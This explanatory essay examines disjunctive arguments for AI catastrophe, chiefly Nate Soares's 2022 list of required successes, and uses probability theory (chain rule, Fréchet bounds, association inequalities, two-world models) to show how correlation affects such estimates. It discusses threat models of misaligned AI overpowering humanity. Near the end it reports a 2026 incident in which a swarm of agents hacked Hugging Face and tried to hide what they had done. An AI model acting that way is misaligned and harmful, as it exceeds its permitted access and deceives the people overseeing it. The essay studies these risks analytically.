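# Disjunctive arguments for AI doom and correlated institutional failure

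## What does it mean to say that AI catastrophe is disjunctive?

In a disjunctive argument for AI catastrophe, disaster is likely because humanity can fail to handle advanced artificial intelligence in many separate ways, and any one of those failures is enough to cause it. AI catastrophe, or "doom", means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI. The argument comes mainly from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, gave its fullest statement in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90 percent.

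Critics object that the successes humanity needs tend to occur together, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Soares accepts this, and attributes most of the failures to a common cause, the general incompetence of human institutions. The dispute is over whether that reply supports or weakens the 90 percent estimate.

### The terms of the argument

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky give an example in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researcher Max Harms discusses the same example in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Someone trains an AI to paint a barn red, and it does. The AI may still have no interest in red barns. It may instead have come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or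 seeing bright colours, any of which would have led it to paint the barn red. Misuse is a different problem, in which someone uses a system to cause harm and it does what they intend.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI catastrophe happens. The number means little unless one knows which outcomes and what period it covers. Marcus, in *p(doom)*, takes people to mean the chance of human extinction soon, say within a hundred years. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10 percent a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put "the existential threat" above 50 percent without giving a date. Both remarks appear in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6 percent for misalignment, with no time limit, and a separate 8 percent for misuse, so his estimate roughly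 quadruples if misuse counts.

Some of the people most pessimistic about AI dislike P(doom) as a measure. The post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records Yudkowsky's advice against using it. Harms objects that a single number mixes up whether humanity will build dangerous AI with whether it would survive doing so. P(doom) is still the number people argue over. A figure above 90 percent means the speaker thinks doom is nearly certain, and any P(doom) figure needs a stated time limit and conditions.

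Conjunctive and disjunctive outcomes are easiest to see on a journey. Someone travelling to a wedding takes a train, then a ferry, then a bus, and no other route exists. Arriving on time is conjunctive: it happens only if every one of several conditions holds. Missing the ceremony is disjunctive: it happens if any one of several conditions holds, which in this case means a late train, a late ferry or a late bus. This is one fact about the journey, told once from the side of success and once from the side of failure. Logicians call the rule De Morgan's law. Write S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ for the things that must go right, and F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ for the failure of each. Then:

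P(survival) = P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ)

P(doom) = 1 − P(survival) = P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ)

Saying that any failure is fatal is the same as saying that every success is required. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general form of two limits that follow. Survival is at most as likely as its least likely condition, and doom is at least as likely as the most likely single failure. If one requirement has a 20 percent chance of being met, survival has at most a 20 percent chance, however well everything else goes.

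Describing a risk with "and" or "or" does not settle how big it is, though. If the traveller has the number of a taxi firm that covers the bus route, a late bus ruins the day only if there is also no taxi. Most outcomes can be described either way, depending on which alternatives the person describing them allows for. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Soares with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true (Soares disputed that form of argument with him in 2021). Both kinds of model simplify, since a real disaster may happen if A and B hold together, or if C holds alone.

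A safeguard is anything meant to prevent AI catastrophe, such as a law, a company practice or a research result. Required safeguards are like the legs of the wedding trip, because all of them must work for humanity to survive. Backup safeguards are like the taxi, because any one of them is enough. Soares claims that most of the safeguards that matter are required ones.

Events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the others. Suppose each leg of the trip runs on time nine days in ten. If train faults, ferry crews and bus tyres are unrelated, the traveller arrives on time on about 73 percent of days (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Now suppose instead that only snow causes delays, and that it always delays all three legs. The legs are then correlated, with snow as their common cause, and the traveller arrives on time on 90 percent of days. Each leg is as reliable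 as before, but the failures now fall on the same days. The gap is much wider when each leg runs on time only half the time, with the traveller arriving on time on 12.5 percent of days if the legs are independent and 50 percent if they fail together.

### What Soares thinks has to go right

Soares argued that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity survives in only a narrow range of them. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to expect catastrophe through an unlikely sequence of events, and that they could not see why he was so confident of it. He also rejected a softer reading of his view, that ruin is unlikely but would be harmful enough to deserve attention anyway.

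Soares lists about fifteen things that must go right, in three groups, and calls each group incomplete. One group concerns the state of the world. There has to be a way of deploying an early AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, and it has to work with systems weak enough for their makers to align. A leading organization has to know of such a strategy and accept it. At least one of these organizations needs enough time to build its system, align it and deploy it. Soares thinks this very likely means either that only one organization can build AGI for several years, or that all the organizations able to build it are cautious and avoid putting too much pressure on each other. And no government, local or global, can react so erratically that it stops the group trying to help.

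The next requirement is technical alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The people who do this work must have a central part in developing AGI, and they must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Either the problems must allow different people's efforts to add up, or they must require little sequential work, or the research teams must have a lot of time. Researchers must also do much of the work without an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying misaligned systems until they finish.

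The remaining conditions concern the organizations that reach AGI first. Their teams must care about alignment in the right way. Soares gives the example of a team that gets this wrong because it wants to raise the AGI with kindness and believes that forcing values on it will only make it hate us. The internal bureaucracy must distinguish real solutions from fake ones under immense social and time pressure, possibly while the experts disagree. Staff must be able to detect danger signs, and may need a great deal of standing with their colleagues. The team must not split in a way that spreads the technology, or leak the technology or the insights behind it. A bigger lead could give the team three years to work out alignment instead of six months.

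Soares does not assign a probability to any single condition, so nobody can derive the 90 percent by multiplying. It is an overall judgement, which the list is meant to help readers understand. The list is also less purely conjunctive than it first appears. Several conditions contain an "or", and roughly half of the conditions depend on time: few rivals, no leaks, no schism, problems spotted early, and work that can go on in parallel. Anything that gave the leading developers more time would make all of these easier to meet.

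Soares puts the probability of catastrophe "in our lifetimes" at more than 90 percent, counting only misalignment. He left out misuse because he expects that a world that had cleared all these hurdles would have people reasonable enough to manage the remaining problems. Including misuse could only raise the figure. He writes of "ruin" and of whether "we are to survive", and does not distinguish extinction from a permanent loss of control.

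Soares calls the whole thing a toy model. He says it is too simple because it assumes that humanity faces the alignment problem under some time pressure. Humanity might avoid that, for example by first developing whole-brain emulation (fast and accurate copies of human brains running on computers). The probability of success is therefore at least the chance of avoiding the problem, however long the list grows. Soares is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, and his probability of catastrophe stays above 90 percent with them included. He also grants that some items trade off against each other. Sufficiently good technical solutions might remove the need for good team dynamics or for worldwide coordination, so the factors "aren't totally disjunctive". Each such trade-off turns a required safeguard into a backup, but he does not say how many there are.

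In the comments under Soares's post, a reader who writes as titotal pointed out that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. The reader added that the alignment problem could be real without anyone going extinct. A list of possible failures supports "any failure is fatal" only if each failure leads to a misaligned AGI and that AGI then wins. If people have a fair chance of beating or outlasting the early systems, they might survive any of the failures listed.

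Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution, and a poor one. He cited the board game Go, where only about a year separated the first time an AI beat a human professional from the last time a professional beat the best AI. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint about science but not a proof. Another commenter thought the model left out too many ways for things to go well, including AGI arriving later than MIRI supposes and progress slow enough to allow a huge effort after the first accidents.

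### Soares's reply on correlation

Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, the mistake of splitting an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a figure that is too low. In the post, he imagines a reader accusing him of the same mistake, since a method that can make doom look improbable can surely make survival look improbable too. The objection is fair, because three groups of conditions at 46 percent each multiply to just under 10 percent, and 46 percent is not an extreme estimate for any of them.

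"Yes, they are correlated," Soares answers, especially because "the world is derpy", meaning clumsy and inept. This is the incompetence premise, that humanity's institutions are generally too incompetent to handle advanced AI, which makes their failures correlated. He illustrates it with the US federal response to COVID-19 and with the state of alignment research, most of which does not seem to him to even try to engage with the lethal problems. For the same reason, he rejects the hope that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI failure, would prompt stronger safeguards. The pandemic was itself a kind of warning shot, and he did not see a competent response to it. He does not trust shocks in general to bring improvement either. After the 2012 election he was cautiously optimistic that pressure in the US electorate would push both parties somewhere better, but the 2016 election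 was not what he had hoped for.

From the correlation he draws a consequence that cuts against his own side. If humanity manages one of these tasks, that is a reason to expect it to manage the rest, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. There comes a point where adding items to the list stops helping the pessimist. "No amount of listing out more problems" can push his probability of survival below the probability that he is simply wrong about humanity's future competence. (Strictly, this floor also needs a competent humanity to be nearly sure of getting through, which he seems to take for granted.)

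That makes the argument depend on one judgement rather than on the length of the list. The only variable Soares knows of that could defeat the argument, and lower his confidence with it, is whether humanity will quickly come to handle AGI far more competently than it seems to handle anything else. Institutions performing at their usual standard would not be enough.

Soares suspects that many people assume this about the part of the problem they know least. Technical people see that the technical side is in a shambles and imagine that the policy people have things under control, while policy people imagine the reverse. He calls this a generalized Gell-Mann amnesia, after the newspaper reader who spots every error in a story about his own field and then trusts the next page. He still has some hope because he may be wrong about competence, his whole model may be badly off in some other way,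 or humanity may, with "teeny" probability, walk the tightrope. He gives these three possibilities less than 10 percent combined and does not say how much each contributes.

### Related statements, before and since

Soares says he mostly agrees with *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), a list of 43 points that he describes as very disjunctive. Yudkowsky writes mainly about the technical problem, and the outcome he has in mind is literally the death of everyone. He thinks alignment is possible, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He argues that failure is fatal because developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everybody, and must do so before less careful groups catch up. He estimates that two years after the leading group can destroy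 the world, five others can as well. Either restriction alone, a single try with unlimited time or limited time with unlimited safe tries, would in his view be terrifying by historical standards. Soares's own list presupposes the single try, because a failure that people can survive and learn from is not fatal. Yudkowsky turns to institutions towards the end of his list, where he complains that a world on course to survive would have had a written plan decades ago.

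The most modest version is MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which Bensinger wrote in April 2023. He gives ten reasons for worry and thinks people could address each one on its own, but finds the combination very dark. He cites Soares for the claim that disaster scenarios are disjunctive. He writes that this is no "knock-down argument", because NASA succeeds at most of its rocket launches even though each one needs many things to go right simultaneously. The framing shows how a reasonable person could arrive at a high P(doom), but the evidence has to justify that estimate. That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than the title of Soares's post. The NASA comparison is also incomplete, because rocket engineers learn from failed launches, and Yudkowsky argues that AGI developers will not have that chance.

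Bensinger also cites Jack Rabuck's observation about Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thought humanity would end only if many things all happened, so that preventing any one of them would save everyone, whereas Yudkowsky thought humanity would survive only if many things all went right. Each therefore thought the other was making an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

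Whether uncertainty should raise or lower an estimate of the risk also depends on which picture one starts from. Yudkowsky holds that nobody may "milk" uncertainty for good outcomes. For example, a person who is unsure how rockets work should not conclude that theirs has an even chance of reaching the Moon. In a conversation that Bensinger reproduces, Aryeh Englander accepted this for doubts within Yudkowsky's picture but not for doubts about the picture itself. He argued that if other researchers' models might be correct, and those models imply lower risk, then giving them some weight must lower the estimate. Yudkowsky answered that optimists gather around every hard problem, so their presence is no evidence that this one is easy. Englander is right about the arithmetic, since someone at 95 percent who gives one-fifth weight to a model with a 10 percent risk ends up at 78 percent. Their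 real disagreement is over whether the rival models deserve that much weight.

By 2025 the claim had become conditional. Harms, defending the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, states its thesis as "if anyone builds ASI with modern methods, everyone will die". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people at everything.) He treats whether humanity will build ASI and what people should do about it as separate questions. The conditional thesis is not a P(doom), and Harms insists that it comes with conditional hope. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Soares and Yudkowsky, 2025), an introduction published some months before the book and independently of it, takes the same position. It reduces the case to five points: AI has no ceiling at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, the goals will very likely be wrong, wrong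 goals would be lethal, and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

Four of those points form a chain that leads to doom, which is the form of argument critics prefer. The book's reviewer in Lawfare tests each link, asking how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The point about policy marks a bigger change. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, and that restraint by the powerful only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress halts everywhere. In Soares's list, governments appear mostly as a possible obstacle. According to Harms, MIRI's greatest hope now is a global ban that slows AI down enough for alignment research to catch up. A ban would not solve the alignment problem, but it would make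 all the conditions that depend on time easier to meet. It would also add a very large new condition, that governments agree to the ban and keep it.

Harms comes closest to restating the old argument when he says that the "humans remain in power" story "is vulnerable from many directions". He mentions gradual disempowerment, a lone rogue system among many aligned ones, dangers nobody has thought of, and misuse, which Soares had left out of his figure.

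Soares's latest estimate covers a decade rather than a lifetime. In 2026 a podcast host asked him whether he saw a better than even chance that humans will be gone in ten years, and he replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. This is compatible with his figure of 90 percent in a lifetime, so it doesn't show that he has become less confident. He also said that he does not think the outcome is inevitable. He compared his confidence to predicting a game against the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of the result but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. This comparison is also disjunctive, but it involves one stronger opponent with many ways to win, whereas the 2022 list involves many human safeguards that must all hold. It supports the premise that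 titotal found missing, but has no bearing on whether institutions are competent.

Neither the five points of *The Problem* nor the interview, as Gioino reports it, repeats the list of required successes or the reply on correlation, so the 2022 post remains the version to test. Soares now sounds a little different on warning shots. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Gioino reports that Soares found the incident hopeful because the public had seen parts of his argument borne out and nobody knows of any lasting damage. Two months later, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) urged readers to heed the warning signs and act. He had said that a rapid gain in competence would overturn his view, and hope that people will notice is still well short of that.

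## What does correlation do to a long chain of required successes?

If survival requires ten safeguards to work, each with an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of survival is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. Soares does not multiply the probabilities this way because he grants that the successes are correlated. Correlation can raise the chance of survival several hundredfold, even if each safeguard still has a 50 percent chance of working.

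### What multiplying assumes

The exact rule for the probability that several things all happen is the chain rule:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the chance of the second success in a world where the first has already happened, and the last factor is the chance of the final success in a world where everything else has gone right. The rule holds however the conditions are related. If they are independent, each conditional probability equals the plain one and the chain rule reduces to the product rule:

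P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ)

The product rule can give wrong answers when events are not independent. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call it a "pernicious" myth that risk analysts may ignore dependence altogether. They add that some analysts know better but ignore it anyway because they lack data.

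A jar of jelly beans shows how large the error can get. The beans in a big jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. Any one bean has a one-in-three chance of being blue, so the product rule, which treats the draws as independent, gives a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁸ that 100 beans are all blue. The correct chance is one in three, because once the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, and the other 99 factors in the chain rule are all 1.

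Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but it is a mistake to leave the later ones at their starting values. A commenter under *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI alignment, makes this point with a chain of four conditions. To judge the fourth, one has to imagine a world where the first three have come true and ask what one would have learned there.

The same commenter cautions that a development team that notices and fixes problem A, then B, then C has shown that it repairs things after they go wrong, which makes it less likely to prevent problem D. A team that had prevented all the small problems in advance would give more grounds for hope. One of Soares's conditions is that researchers perceive every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and a long record of successful repairs is poor evidence that they will.

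### How far correlation can move the answer

Often people have some idea of each separate chance and very little idea of how the conditions are connected. The Fréchet bounds (or Boole–Fréchet bounds) give the range that remains possible in that case:

max(0, P(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest P(Sᵢ)

The upper bound is the weakest-link limit from the wedding journey. The lower bound is 100 percent minus the sum of the failure rates. If ten conditions each fail 5 percent of the time and no two failures coincide, 50 percent of cases contain a failure. Any overlap reduces that share, so all ten conditions succeed at least half the time. If the failure rates add up to 100 percent or more, the failures may cover every case, and the lower bound is zero.

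Ferson and colleagues illustrate the two-event case with circles in a square of area 1, where area represents probability. One circle covers 29 percent of the square and the other 22 percent. If the events are independent, the overlap is 0.29 × 0.22, or about 6.4 percent. Sliding the circles apart reduces the overlap to zero, and placing the small circle inside the large one raises it to 22 percent. In *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, Salako (2025) proves bounds of this kind for the probability that at least k of n events happen. The bounds above are the case where k equals n. These bounds are all sharp, meaning that some pattern of dependence reaches each one, so narrowing the range requires information about the dependence.

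If ten conditions each have a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance that all ten are met can be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, depending on how they are correlated. If they are independent, it is about 0.1 percent. Correlation can lower that figure by at most a tenth of a percentage point or raise it by nearly fifty points.

Which way they push it depends on a property that reliability engineers worked out in the 1960s. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a report from Boeing's research laboratories, call random quantities T₁, …, Tₙ "associated" if

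Cov[F(T₁, …, Tₙ), G(T₁, …, Tₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when one of the quantities increases. Covariance is positive when two things tend to be high together. In terms of safeguards, take any two scores that can only improve when a safeguard goes from failing to working. If the safeguards are associated, the two scores never tend to move in opposite directions.

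From this definition the authors derive the inequality that matters here:

P(all succeed) ≥ P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ)

To prove this, let X₁ be 1 if the first safeguard works and 0 if it fails, and define X₂ through Xₙ the same way for the others. Neither X₁ nor the product X₂X₃…Xₙ, which is 1 only if all the rest work, can fall when a safeguard improves, so their covariance is at least zero. The chance that everything works is therefore at least P(S₁) times the chance that all the rest work. Repeating this step for the remaining safeguards gives the product of their individual success probabilities as a lower bound. A similar argument shows that the chance of every safeguard failing is at least the product of the individual failure probabilities, so backups may protect less than they would if failures were independent.

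The definition has to be this demanding because checking the safeguards in pairs is not enough. Suppose that exactly two of three safeguards succeed 60 percent of the time, with each pair equally likely, and that none succeed the rest of the time. Each safeguard then succeeds 40 percent of the time. Any given pair succeeds together 20 percent of the time, more than the 16 percent that independence would give, but all three never succeed together.

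Esary and colleagues show that independent quantities are associated, and that any quantities which never fall when associated ones rise are associated too. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) develops the theory further and shows that it is enough to test functions that take only two values. Suppose, roughly as Soares describes the situation, that each success needed to survive AI depends on humanity's general competence plus some luck of its own, and that more competence never hurts. Then the successes are associated, and the product of their individual probabilities is a lower limit on the probability of survival.

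The assumption could fail where meeting one condition makes another less likely to be met. For example, keeping insights secret protects a developer's lead, but it may also make it harder for outside experts to notice a fake alignment solution. Such conflicts can bring the chance of joint success below the product of the individual probabilities. With ten conditions at 50 percent each, that product is only about 0.1 percent, so the chance can't fall much further.

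Esary and colleagues wanted a lower bound on the reliability of machines, and describe theirs as conservative, "as is usually desired in practice". An engineer who underestimates a machine's reliability may spend too much on spare parts. Someone estimating P(doom) has no such reason to prefer errors in one direction, but multiplying the success probabilities of a list of required safeguards errs towards overestimating doom.

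### A model with two possible worlds

The bounds leave a very wide range, and getting a single number requires specifying where the correlation comes from. Soares traces it to competence, so the simplest model has two possible worlds. In the first, which has probability 0.4, humanity is competent and each of the ten conditions succeeds with probability 0.95. In the second, humanity is incompetent and each succeeds with probability 0.2. The conditions are independent within each world. These numbers are only illustrative.

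Each condition still has a 50 percent chance overall, since 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. But the chance that all ten succeed is now

0.4 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

or about 24 percent, some 245 times the product. Practically all of it comes from the competent world. The incompetent world contributes about 6 chances in 100 million.

The chain rule shows how this happens. The first success has a 50 percent chance. An observer who sees it should raise the probability of competence from 40 to 76 percent, which raises the chance of the second success to 77 percent. After two successes, the probability of competence is 94 percent and the next success has a 90 percent chance. From the fifth condition on, each factor is very close to 95 percent. Each of the ten conditions has a 50 percent chance on its own, but most of the doubt is about competence, which the first few results nearly settle.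 If the first condition fails, the probability of competence drops from 40 to 4 percent.

So far the model bears out what Soares says about correlation.

### Does the chance of competence put a floor under survival?

In the model, the probability of survival falls below Soares's floor, which is the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. That floor is 40 percent, but survival is 24 percent with ten conditions and about 3 percent with fifty.

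A competent world can still fail. If c is the probability that the world is competent and q is the chance that a competent world passes each of n tests, the chance of survival is very nearly c × qⁿ. For any q below 1, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. If q is 95 percent, every 13 or 14 additional tests halve the chance of survival.

The floor does hold in the jelly bean example, because a blue jar yields a blue bean every time. The chance of drawing only blue beans stays at one in three however many one takes. If 5 percent of the beans in the "blue" jar are some other colour, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row falls to about 0.2 percent. For survival to stay within a tenth of Soares's floor (36 percent or more in the model), a competent world would have to pass each of ten tests about 99 percent of the time, or each of fifty tests about 99.8 percent of the time.

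Competence could also vary continuously. Suppose the chance of passing is the same for every test but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Considered alone, each condition again has a 50 percent chance of being met. The factors in the chain rule are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the chance of passing all n tests is 1/(n + 1). As before, the chance of survival falls far more slowly than under independence but still approaches zero as n grows.

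| Required conditions, each at 50 percent | Independent | Two worlds | Unknown competence, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 38.5% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 24% | 9% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 3% | 2% |

Soares is right if by competence he means the ability to pass every test almost without fail. That definition makes the floor solid but also lower, because he is less likely to have underrated humanity by that much than to have underrated it somewhat. A person who gives 40 percent probability to a world that passes 95 percent of its tests should give less to one that passes 99.8 percent.

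The fall from 24 to 3 percent also depends on the forty extra conditions being new requirements. If someone instead splits each of the original ten into five smaller steps, a competent world passes each step about 99 percent of the time, and survival stays at 24 percent. If the extra conditions are new, Soares concedes more than he needs to, because listing further problems does lower the chance of survival, though much more slowly than under the product rule.

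### The same assumption in a forecast of low risk

Arguments that AI risk is low can also multiply probabilities too freely, as if each step were independent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, does this with Carlsmith's six-step model, in which every step must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. The long chain here leads to doom, so assuming independence lowers the estimate of risk.

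Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe, given that someone invents AGI, with no time limit. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Average estimates for the six steps ranged from 57 percent, for a misaligned system growing powerful enough to disempower roughly all of humanity, to 97 percent, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gave 18.7 percent, close to the 23.2 percent average among respondents who estimated the whole risk directly.

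Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of aliens. To build each synthetic forecast, Bates drew one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplied the results. After 5,000 rounds, the central estimate was 1.6 percent, and more than half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent. Bates explains the drop by pointing out that one very low answer makes the whole product low, and a very high answer can't raise it again, because multiplying by even 100 percent leaves a number unchanged.

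Each question in the survey was conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying one person's six answers is a correct use of the chain rule. But picking the answers at random from different people assumes that doubts about one step are unrelated to doubts about the next. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy may well also think that people could contain a misbehaving system, and the method separates those opinions. The survey shows some of this clustering. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates counts 19 answers below 10 percent, from ten people, three of whom gave three or more each. Scattering the 19 answers at random over the survey would produce, on average, fewer than one person with three or more.

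Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and later tested how much this matters by keeping each respondent's six answers together. The ordinary average of these forecasts was about 17.3 percent, compared with roughly 9.6 percent for the synthetic forecasts, so treating the doubts as independent had nearly halved the estimated risk. Bates thought an error of that size was tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more.

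Most of the remaining drop comes from summarizing the forecasts with the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that very low forecasts pull down sharply. That method produces the headline 1.6 percent. A commenter under *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed out that the ordinary average of the synthetic forecasts must approach the product of the average answers, with no need for a simulation, and Bates calculated that product as 9.74 percent. Keeping each person's answers together raises the headline figure only to 2.3 percent, while removing the extreme answers raises it to about 7 percent. Another commenter noticed that Bates's own results gave a 7.6 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone imply an overall risk of at least 2.7 percent, so 1.6 percent can't be the probability of catastrophe. Bates replied that the spread of the forecasts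 matters more than any one summary of it, since low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different plans, which is a fair point about planning but doesn't justify the headline figure.

Another commenter in the same discussion wrote that running this kind of survey on a disjunctive model such as Soares's would give a much higher risk, and that the result "would be just as bad". The same handling of uncertainty that made Bates's risk look small would make Soares's look close to certain. The two-world model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 people assess the ten required conditions, and forty of them give every condition 95 percent while sixty give every condition 20 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers gives an average chance of survival of 24 percent. Building synthetic forecasts by drawing each answer from a random respondent gives an average of 0.1 percent, and only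 about one of these forecasts in 10,000 has 95 percent for all ten conditions, as the forty optimists do.

Once the model includes correlation, adding conditions to the list lowers the probability of survival much less. Under independence, four conditions at 50 percent each push survival below 10 percent. In the two-world model it takes 28, and Soares's fifteen or so would leave survival at about 19 percent. The probability of competence has a far stronger effect. Adding two conditions to the original ten lowers survival from 24 to 22 percent, whereas halving the probability of competence lowers it to 12 percent and reduces each condition's own chance to 35 percent. A person who reaches a P(doom) above 90 percent from a list of ordinary length must therefore already think that competence is unlikely, or that even a competent humanity would often fail. Either belief needs evidence about how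 institutions perform, which a longer list of possible failures does not provide.

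## Does breaking a forecast into many steps bias the answer?

A longer list can still change what people believe. A forecaster has to assign a probability to every item, and most people choose moderate ones. Yudkowsky called the result the multiple-stage fallacy. People at MIRI have long made this criticism of low estimates of AI risk, but it applies equally to their own lists of things that must go right.

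Multiplying conditional probabilities by the chain rule is valid, so any error comes from the probability estimates or from treating a step as necessary when it isn't.

### Trump's six stages and Kaufman's reply

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. In an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each, which makes the chance of clearing all six about 1.6 percent. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a March 2016 Facebook post, that Trump had by then cleared four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent.

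Yudkowsky identifies three errors that usually occur together. The first is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver probably judged the later hurdles without allowing for what clearing the earlier ones would reveal about Trump. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know this rule revise their views too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing it. The second error is overlooking other routes to the outcome, which make some of the listed steps unnecessary. He doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. The third is habitually assigning middling probabilities. A long enough list of steps then pushes the estimate for any outcome towards zero, which will tempt a motivated sceptic to add more.

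Yudkowsky thinks the last habit is especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. The market's 74 percent implied roughly a 90 percent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 percent chance that he would then win the convention, estimates that would have sounded rash without a market to support them.

One forecast is weak evidence for a general fallacy, and events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. The comparison with the market is also a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March 2016 knew how Trump had won, by what margins and against which rivals, while Silver the previous August could condition only on Trump winning. Still, that alone should have raised his estimates of Trump's chances of clearing the later hurdles to well above 50 percent.

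Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing a body in the hope of later revival, would work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that same month in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), pointing to a footnote in his original estimate saying that every figure was conditional on the earlier steps going well. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a revived person as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a civilization that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He had also considered another route, physical revival, but put its chance below 0.1 percent because the protective chemicals are so toxic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he set a threshold above which he would have signed up.

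Kaufman conceded part of the criticism. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine being someone who has watched several unlikely things happen. His first version also had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post showed how hard proper conditioning can be. Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3 percent chance that freezing a body and keeping it frozen would go well. If it did go well, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and then somebody would be much more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman's model had about thirty probabilities, and nobody can search through the possible explanations for each one.

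Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step of a "conversion funnel", and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can measure each conditional probability directly, for example by counting how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. AI forecasters can't, because nobody has data on worlds that built advanced AI and failed to align it.

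### How a list changes people's judgement

People tend to misjudge the probability of a compound event when they don't split it into steps. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. Most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, although the run of seven has a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) and the single draw has a 50 percent chance. People also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance.

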